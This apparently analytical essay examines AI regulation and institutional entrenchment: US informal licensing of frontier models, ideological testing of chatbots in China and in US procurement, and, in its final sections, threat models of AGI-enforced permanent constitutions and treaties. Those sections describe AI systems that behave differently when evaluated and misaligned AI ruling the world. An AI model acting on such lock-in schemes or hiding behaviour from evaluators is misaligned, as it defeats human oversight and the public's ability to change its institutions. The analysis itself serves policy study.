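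Supporters of frontier laws can fairly reply that size-based exemptions put the direct costs on the companies that critics expect to benefit. An unregulated market can also entrench incumbents. Before the GDPR took effect, Google's advertising platform already reached 78 percent of the sites that Johnson and colleagues scanned. Leading AI companies have chips, customers and revenue that a newcomer would struggle to match with or without regulation. If Callander is right, delaying regulation also gives them time to turn that money into political power. A fair test would compare a regulated market with the same market without regulation, but nobody has yet done this for frontier AI.

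### Licensing without a statute

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in that part authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

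Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

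Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were now deciding which organisations could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these organisations themselves, through programmes that often included their large business customers. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

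Commentators on both the left and the right call this licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no single step amounts to a licence but that together they do, since the government sets the standard, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets access. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. The description seems fair because, although OpenAI was legally free to refuse, it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

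The legal basis is weak. Four days before the export controls, J. Benton Heath predicted in Just Security that courts would block any permit system without a basis in statute. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules are a strained fit for withdrawing a model. Officials might instead have put the models on the list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded in 2025. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a developer has good reason not to if it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release.

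It is much less clear that the practice protects the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were the ones that lost sales, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that such access should not become "the long-term default". This does not look like the kind of regulation Stigler would have predicted, which an industry acquires for its own benefit. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry would now prefer the formal regulation of the Biden years.

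The practice rewards a good relationship with the White House. A large company has some advantage over a start-up because it can send its chief executive to Washington, but Anthropic's size did not help it while it was fighting the government in court. The list of early users raises a similar problem among customers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations had access by August, with no published criteria. De Mooy expects that researchers and smaller firms will never have the standing to negotiate for a place. A bank or security company on the list can find and fix flaws in its software weeks before a competitor can.

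### Whether an informal practice is easier to undo

A president can revoke an executive order within a day. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. On this view, an informal practice is the least entrenched kind of regime, and people who worry about premature rules should prefer it to a law.

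An informal practice is easier to change than a statute for a president who wants to end it, but it may be harder for everyone else. Congress could forbid the practice, but overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Agencies must normally publish proposed regulations and answer comments on them, whereas the administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported that it was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered and could hardly propose amendments.

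Presidents also have a reason to keep such a power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which may be reasonable at first but later include demands about what a model may say. A president who campaigned against the practice might find it useful after taking office. Parts of the system would also survive a change of policy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order lays the groundwork for a mandatory regime, above all a government test for dangerous ability, even though it rules one out.

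De Mooy fears that White House discretion will become the permanent structure of AI governance. Six months of practice is too little to tell whether it will. The usual signs of entrenchment, such as compliance costs and industry lobbying, would be a poor guide, since the practice could last for years simply because each new president liked having that discretion. A published rule with time limits and a right of appeal would take longer to repeal, but more people could challenge it.

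### Open-weight models and small developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and adapt them. Start-ups can then build products without buying access from a leading company, and universities can study the models' internal workings. These models are among the main competitive checks on the leading companies, and a licensing regime could easily remove them unintentionally. Suppose a licence required developers to monitor users and withdraw a model if something went wrong. A company that runs its model on its own servers could do both, but one that publishes the weights could do neither, because it loses control on publication, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

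AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes the broader case for small developers. It argues for standards that practitioners develop from experience, because a government licence is more likely to become a "competitive moat" around the incumbents. But the incumbents may also have more influence over industry standards than this argument assumes, since they employ most of the practitioners.

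Defenders of licensing start from the same loss of control over published models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of an order, but nobody can switch off a published model, so a mistaken release is permanent. Governments therefore have a reason to be stricter with published models even if they have no interest in protecting Anthropic. A dangerous model is also no safer because a small company made it. If the only way to control a particular ability is to limit who has it, a rule that does so will reduce competition even if the people who wrote it acted in good faith.

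For most models, these positions conflict less than the debate suggests. A government could leave open-weight models alone unless a test found a specific ability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and it could pay for the test so that small developers don't have to. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) adds that any licensing of weights should include the protections that American law gives to speech, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. If a frontier open-weight model fails the test, however, no policy can satisfy every side.

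### OpenAI's federal blueprint

On 2 June 2026, the date of Trump's order, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It asks Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, strengthen the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. OpenAI writes that such a framework should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law".

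Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of OpenAI's blueprint in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and found that OpenAI says the plan would protect small companies but doesn't set out how. A company would have few obligations while it stayed small, but when it tried to enter the frontier tier, the audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth". OpenAI specifies neither the threshold for that tier nor who pays. Until Congress settles both, nobody can tell whether the plan would protect newcomers or keep them out.

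CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan reasonably criticises this as a safety weakness, since the check would be weakest when the agency was busiest. For newcomers, though, it is one of the plan's better features, because the agency could not refuse them permission or hold them up for years when it was overworked. Anthropic's plan, which would let the government block or reverse a release, offers more safety but would also create a licensing power that incumbents could try to capture.

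OpenAI's plan could help incumbents in less visible ways. CAISI would develop its tests with the leading developers and rely on measurements they supplied. Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the framework, because the tests determine what a neutral law requires in practice. This resembles Callander's prediction about standards, and amending the statute would not remove the influence. Khan accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise, but wants the government to publish the test methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision on their wording.

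Federal agencies would also stop buying products for sensitive uses if those products were built on unevaluated frontier models. If CAISI had evaluated only a few companies' models, agencies could in effect be required to buy from those companies. Another provision would give developers legal certainty when they share safety information. Khan reads it as a request for protection from antitrust law. Such protection has precedents for sharing narrow facts about cyberattacks, but sharing best practices and evaluation methods is closer to coordinating how the industry works. Companies could use the same meetings to agree on when to release models or how high the bar for newcomers should be. The plan also leaves a gap in incident reporting that favours open-weight developers, who would have little to report because they cannot observe what users do with a downloaded model.

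Her greatest concern is that Congress could preempt the states in a single vote, while the tests and qualified auditors would take years to develop. Until the federal system worked, the leading companies would have fewer obligations than they have now, and they could help write the tests. Preemption is also among the hardest parts to revisit once it is law. Congress could avoid much of this by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement was working. With roughly five frontier developers to examine, it could also have government staff do the assessments instead of waiting for a private auditing industry to form, and make a newcomer's first assessment free.

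## What happens when governments set ideological requirements for AI models?

A government that can test AI models before release can check their political opinions as well as whether they help with weapons. China already tests chatbots for political opinions before companies may offer them to the public, and the United States requires chatbots sold to the federal government to be politically neutral. These rules are among the newest in AI, and because they concern values as well as facts, a mistake in them would be harder to prove than a mistake in setting a compute threshold.

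### China's conditions for release

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English text from Sidley) requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to "adhere to the core socialist values" and bars them from inciting subversion of state power. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had accepted 346 such filings by the end of March 2025.

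The first draft, from April 2023, would have required a government review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final version dropped the fines and limited the review to services for the public.

The core socialist values are twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. These terms are too abstract to test a chatbot against, so their practical meaning comes from a national standard on security, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The standard, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists 31 risks and counts eight of them as violations of the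 core values. The eight include inciting separatism and harming "the national image", but also promoting terrorism or pornography, which many other governments restrict.

Companies build banks of test questions covering these risks and update them at least once a month. The main tests are as follows.

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
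| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5 percent refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |

The third test's questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model can refuse at most 15 of the 300 questions. A developer of a general chatbot therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse to discuss politics. The model's answers must also avoid harming the national image, which gives the developer a reason to train it to give an acceptable account of Chinese politics.

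The standard also restricts training data. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". A developer that uses foreign data must combine it with domestic data in reasonable proportions.

The catalogue entry *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) classes the document as a "recommended" national standard, so compliance is formally optional. CSET also doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely. But the drafters wrote it to support the filing process, so a company that wants its filing accepted would take a considerable risk by ignoring the tests.

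### The American order and its contract clauses

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only large language models built according to two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate on factual questions and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

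Trump's main example was an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers, which was a factual error. But his order's definition of DEI is much broader and includes incorporating concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many social scientists use these concepts and others reject them, so the order favors one side of a dispute while requiring neutrality.

The order's effects are milder than its language. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing how it shaped the model, for example by showing the agency its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything). Trump also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

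The White House budget office turned the order into guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of "prompt pair" tests. For example, a tester might ask for one essay supporting stricter immigration rules and another supporting looser ones, then compare how readily and thoroughly the model responded. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

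Merve Hickok complained in Lawfare in March that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts (Hickok 2026). The agencies' clauses have since given officials more tools, though not consistently.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May instruction to its contracting staff, contains the strictest wording. Contractors must ensure that a model's default answers do not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". They must test for bias using question sets the government defines or approves, check compliance every year, and include the same clause in every subcontract. The department can withhold payment if they fail to correct a violation.

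The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing contracts for the whole government, started with similar aims and then scaled them back. Its March 2026 draft called for commercial efforts towards neutrality and named DEI as a dogma, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) covers the June draft, which barred vendors from putting "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model through its training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. Officials could have tested models without warning, using benchmarks they did not have to reveal beforehand, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

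Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to the GSA's AI clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made the practical point that most contractors did not build the models they sell and cannot guarantee that those models are neutral.

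The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, and so has the ban on partisan judgments. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design and train models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of a model at any time. Four days later, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had told its buyers how to apply the two principles.

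The GSA's rule has been easy to change so far. It went through three versions in about seven months, mainly because well-organised vendors objected. China's final 2023 rules were also milder than the draft, but officials later added the detailed tests.

### How a purchasing rule reaches other customers

China's ideological tests for AI models reach much further than the American ones, and critics who describe the two systems as equivalent are wrong. A company that fails China's tests cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. Under the American rule, a company that fails loses federal customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else, so citizens remain free to use a model that the government considers biased.

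A purchasing rule can still affect ordinary users, because developers normally train one model and sell it to everybody. A company can cheaply write a system prompt for federal customers. But if officials object to something the model learned in training, the company must either maintain a separate federal version or change the model for all its customers. The June draft of the GSA clause covered training data, so it would have applied this pressure directly. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that the draft would also have reached developers that had no contract with the government.

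The final GSA clause is weaker, though it still covers how vendors "design, train, and configure" a model. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias or makes the model less truthful. A routine update for all customers could trigger this duty, so product teams have some reason to consider how federal officials might react when planning one.

Direct revenue is probably not the main source of pressure. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for one dollar. Companies that charge so little must want something else from the relationship, such as future contracts, a reputation for reliability, or the goodwill of officials who may soon decide when the companies can release their next models.

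The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a government can do more to a supplier than stop buying from it. The dispute was about limits on the use of Anthropic's model Claude, not the political content of its answers. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

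Courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Any company that shapes its own model has that ability, so if the reasoning survives, a supplier that argues with officials about a model's values will have to consider the risk of a designation as well as the loss of the contract.

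In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. An Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law. On 1 March his ministry advised large platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indians, and to make sure that models did not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. Start-ups and investors protested, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the need for permission but kept the language on bias and elections. The advisory had no clear basis in statute, which is probably why the ministry could issue it and partly withdraw it so quickly. The episode also suggests that a government may readily treat an unflattering answer about its leader as bias.

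### Separating the rules from the training data

Chinese models could answer political questions differently from other models because the government requires it, or because developers train them on text from a country where the government controls the press. The distinction matters for entrenchment because a developer can stop following a repealed rule at once, but the censored text will still be in the training data.

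Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared four Chinese and five American models in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). They repeatedly asked each model the same 145 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less accurate.

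Comparing models' answers across languages helps separate the effects of censored training text from those of developers' deliberate choices. If censored text were the whole explanation, Chinese models should behave much like American ones in English, where their training data is more varied, and American models should behave much like Chinese ones in Chinese. Pan and Xu found that switching languages made a smaller difference than switching between Chinese and American models. This points to deliberate choices by developers, who must comply with the Interim Measures. It does not prove that the rules caused every refusal, since a nervous company might restrict its model more than officials ask. The models also predate the national standard, which limits refusals, so newer ones may refuse less and give approved answers more often.

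In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity reported that it had retrained DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are public, on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects that China censors. It said the new version discussed these subjects freely and reasoned about as well as the original. The refusals were therefore fairly superficial, and another company could remove them. But most people who download a model will not retrain it this way, and the original weights contain the refusals even when they are used abroad, although the Interim Measures do not apply to services offered only outside China.

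State media also affects models' answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese training text for passages matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. About 1.6 percent of the documents matched, roughly forty times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher among documents about Chinese leaders and institutions. When the researchers trained an open-weight model further on this material, it answered questions about China's government more favourably. This experiment is their strongest evidence because they changed only the training data.

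They also found that commercial models, including American ones, described China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. Across many countries, models were more favourable to a government when asked in that country's language if the press there was less free. This pattern across countries is only a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ in other ways. No AI rule required American companies to produce these answers. They trained their models on the text that was available, so a government that controls its newspapers can influence a foreign model without regulating it.

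Governments have begun to run such comparisons themselves. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The result agrees in direction with the academic work, but an agency of a rival government chose the narratives and judged the answers.

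Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on the American order. Such an experiment would be difficult because the order gave companies another reason to do something many of their customers already wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in autumn 2025, after Trump signed the order and before the budget office issued its guidance. They may have been preparing for federal buyers, responding to years of complaints from conservative users, or both.

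### How a requirement could outlast its authors

Test questions can outlast the policy behind them. China's standard began as a technical document in February 2024, available in translation from AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A standards committee circulated a draft national standard that May, and the government issued the final version in April 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it. By now they have question banks, trained reviewers and software that sorts text into the standard's 31 categories. If Beijing relaxed the policy, these companies would still have models and procedures designed for the old one, and little reason to be the first to depart from it.

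American contracts could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The budget office's guidance ends in December 2027, but the Department of Energy left its own instruction in force until someone replaces or cancels it. A five-year contract signed in November 2027 would carry the neutrality clause until 2032, well into the next presidency. The GSA's clause also remains policy until the agency rescinds it, and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) predicts that a formal rulemaking will follow. A later administration can still easily undo these rules by declining to enforce the clauses in its own contracts, so they would persist mainly through neglect.

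A slant could also persist through training data, because people publish text that models wrote and developers then collect it to train the next model. Suppose a repealed rule had pushed models 100 points away from the public's views on some scale, and that half of each new model's political training text comes from the previous model and half from people. If people's views do not change, the slant halves with each generation without any new legislation, and falls to about 6 points after four generations.

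The result changes if people learn from the models. Suppose that in each generation the public also moves 5 percent of the way towards the current model. After four generations the models are at about 13 points and the public at about 9, and both then settle permanently at around 9. These numbers are invented. New human writing no longer pulls the models all the way back because people have absorbed part of the slant. In reality, events, families and foreign media would also keep moving opinion, so the effect would be strongest where people have few other sources.

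There is decent evidence that official teaching changes people's views. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks province by province. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) surveyed almost 2,000 Peking University students and compared those who had used the new books with those from the same provinces who had just missed them. The new books increased students' trust in the government and their scepticism of free markets, as intended. AI models may influence people less than a compulsory course does, since users choose their questions, but people will consult them for much longer than they attend school. *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) reports an American experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar political questions with a chatbot. Those who got a secretly partisan version moved towards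 its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. The study measured opinions straight afterwards, so it cannot show how long the change lasts.

Lifting censorship may not be enough to undo its effects. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave Beijing university students free tools to bypass China's internet controls. About half never used them, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news. When the researchers also paid students to read such news for a few months, the students developed a lasting interest in it. People who grow up using a restricted AI model might likewise see no need for another one, though the students did change their habits when given a reason to.

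Later governments can also inherit the tools and use them for other ends. The GSA lets officials test for any "other factors determined by the Government", so a future administration could use the same testing system to look for climate scepticism or criticism of the president, without asking Congress. American AI policy has already been repurposed in a similar way. In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced President Biden's guidance on government AI but kept its requirement for a chief AI officer in each agency, and those officers now help apply rules that Biden would not have written. Giving an existing office a new purpose is easier than creating one, whether or not AI could one day enforce such rules permanently.

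### Whether a government should require neutrality

Defenders of the American order point out that no model is free of values, because unelected developers choose the training data, decide which answers to reward and write the system prompt. They argue that an elected government has a better right than a company in San Francisco to choose the values in a model that processes veterans' claims. They add that a buyer can normally specify what it wants, and that an agency doesn't violate free speech when it orders an encyclopaedia and rejects one that is full of errors.

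This is a good argument for setting terms on the government's copy of a model, but a weaker one for influencing the copies everyone else uses. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in a 2013 case about AIDS funding. It held that Congress could decide what its money paid for, but could not make organisations adopt the government's opposition to prostitution as their own policy, because that reached beyond the funded programme. The case concerned grants rather than purchases, and courts have not settled whether a model's answers are anyone's speech. Still, a clause about configuring the federal version seems more likely to survive a legal challenge than one about training data.

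China's government can make only part of this argument. It can fairly object that its citizens should not have to accept values chosen by American companies. But it forbids the public services that would let those citizens compare answers, and they cannot vote out the officials who approve the list of risks. This also makes the government's errors harder to find. A developer that trains on filtered text and tests against approved answers will get a high score whether or not those answers are true.

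Neutrality is also hard to define, even for officials who sincerely want it. The two American principles can conflict. If someone asks who won the 2020 presidential election, the truthful answer is Joe Biden, but that answer disadvantages the viewpoint that Trump won. This would be a problem for a contractor who read the Department of Energy clause literally. Officials would presumably favour the truthful answer here, but on questions such as the causes of racial inequality, they would first have to agree on what is true.

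Nevertheless, some kinds of bias are measurable. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers instructed a model to be neutral, people rated its answers as less slanted. The agreement between Republicans and Democrats suggests that the complaint behind the order had some basis. It does not establish that models should match the middle of American opinion, which may not look neutral in a country like Denmark.

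Prompt pairs avoid some of this difficulty because they compare how a model treats two sides rather than measuring what it believes. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs in its 2025 test. Its two models scored 94 and 95 percent for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 89 percent. But Anthropic wrote the prompts and used one of its own models to grade the responses. Someone also has to decide which disputes have two respectable sides, because a model shouldn't give equal treatment to both sides of a settled question, such as whether gravity exists.

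Most federal work does not need an answer to that question. Vought observes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cyberattacks, and the same is true of tools that check invoices or claims. An agency could require such tools to be accurate at their task and their system prompts to be disclosed. It could reserve political tests for chatbots that answer the public's questions, and publish the test questions afterwards so that critics can check how officials chose them.

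## Could AI enforcement make institutions permanent?

A future president could end the federal neutrality rules for chatbots by telling officials to stop enforcing them. Every regime so far has relied on people to enforce its rules, and people die, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a government with AGI could enforce its rules without people, and that those rules might then last for millions of years. They claim only that this will be feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to try it.

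### Why institutions have changed so far

When founders die, their successors often want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, and a leader's death matters mainly in regimes strong enough to survive other threats.

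Even loyal successors have to interpret the text the founders left. It records only a small part of what the founders thought, so when a new technology raises a question they never considered, their successors decide the answer.

Rulers also depend on soldiers and police, who can start a coup or stand aside while others carry one out. Foreign powers can end a regime too, as when Germany's defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. They can also weaken a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

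### A constitution with an AI to enforce it

The philosopher William MacAskill outlines the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one country, company or coalition dominates the world militarily and wants to keep a constitution forever. It would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue its enforcement as a goal. The drafters could discuss thousands of hypothetical cases with the AGI, giving it a much fuller record of their intentions than any text could.

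The rulers then give the AGI power. The AGI might run the government itself, or the rulers might design all military and police robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. The robots would also look for anyone building robots without the same loyalty. There would be no human soldiers to join a coup. If AI systems also produced the energy and goods the government needed, a general strike would not threaten it either.

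Next, the rulers store copies of the AGI in many places. Suppose five data centres each hold one, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of being damaged in a given year. The chance that most of the copies fail in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. With eleven copies, it is about 1 in 2 billion. These odds hold only if the failures are independent, so the data centres must be far enough apart that no single disaster could destroy them all.

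But an AGI that works in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. The rulers therefore keep the original version and reload it to check later ones. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add further precautions. The institution could load many copies of the original, describe the same case to each in a different order, and compare their answers. If an argument repeatedly led the copies to reject the constitution, the institution could stop its AI systems from considering it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress. This would be a terrible way to live, but it would make the rules easier to preserve. This option is why they are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for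 millions of years on Earth.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

MacAskill suggests that two countries could do something similar with a treaty if both designed their military and police AIs to obey it. Each would need to verify that the other had done so. He thinks this verification is possible in principle if researchers learn to read a system's goals from its weights, which they cannot yet do reliably.

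*Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a more modest version in which a state's AI agents would follow its instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Such a treaty would be harder to break than an ordinary one, but no harder to change. It could keep the usual clauses on review, amendment, withdrawal and expiry, and the agents would have to look up later agreements between the parties because the international rules for interpreting treaties require it.

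It might even be too easy to change. Those rules of interpretation also take account of how states apply a treaty in practice, so someone could change the agents' behaviour by planting false records of this practice, without any state agreeing to an amendment. The proposal mentions a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. One defence is to have the agents accept only authenticated records. It would be harder to distinguish an agent that follows the treaty from one that follows it only when somebody is watching.

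### Which assumptions carry the most weight

A permanent constitution requires reliable alignment, control over force, and no successful challenge from outside. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that developers could give an AGI the right goals and keep those goals from drifting. But they think the task would be easier for a dominant institution than for today's companies, because it could make do with human-level AI, spend years on testing and ban competing systems.

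A mistake in alignment would still do the most damage, because the rulers would copy it along with everything else. Eleven copies protect against a fire, but if they all misunderstand the constitution in the same way, a majority vote among them would not correct the error. Tests may not reveal the problem. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents often know when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. The three authors expect that a bad enough alignment failure would leave misaligned AI ruling the world rather than bring back ordinary politics.

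The chance to build such an institution depends mostly on control over force. The argument is about how a power that already dominates the world could keep that position. MacAskill thinks AI could speed up technological progress so much that a small lead would become decisive. He and Fin Moorhouse also warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies, by saving more or ignoring environmental rules. These are reasons to take the possibility of such dominance seriously, but they are weaker than the arguments about copying and storage. A single country could build an AI-enforced constitution at home without dominating the world, but it would have to hold off every other country.

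Once a power dominated, outside challenges would matter less. The main exception the authors discuss is alien civilisations, and they do not expect to meet any for billions of years. They worry more about hacking, since one flaw might bring down a highly centralised system.

An institution can do great harm without being permanent. An institution with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be less than one in a million. But even if AI enforcement only cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the institution would still have an even chance of lasting almost seven centuries.

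AI enforcement could also make ordinary laws harder to change. Police today catch only some offenders, which leaves room for civil disobedience. Kolt writes that if AI agents detected every violation, people who wanted to challenge a law might face punishment before they could make their case in court. A government could enforce laws this way without AGI or world domination.

### Lock-in escape velocity

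MacAskill thinks rulers could reach permanence in stages. He imagines the leaders of a world government who are secure for only ten years. They use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. The leaders would not need to plan for permanent rule at the start, since they might first protect only their own positions and later begin to make particular laws permanent.

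The claim depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in every stage, even as the stages double in length. They then have about a 35 percent chance of completing ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and will eventually lose power. If the risk instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

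MacAskill gives some reasons to expect rulers' risk of losing power to decline, including better surveillance, longer lives and superhuman advisers. But past rulers also used their power to gain more of it, and most fell anyway. Without AI that can replace soldiers and officials, there is little reason to think the risk would keep declining.

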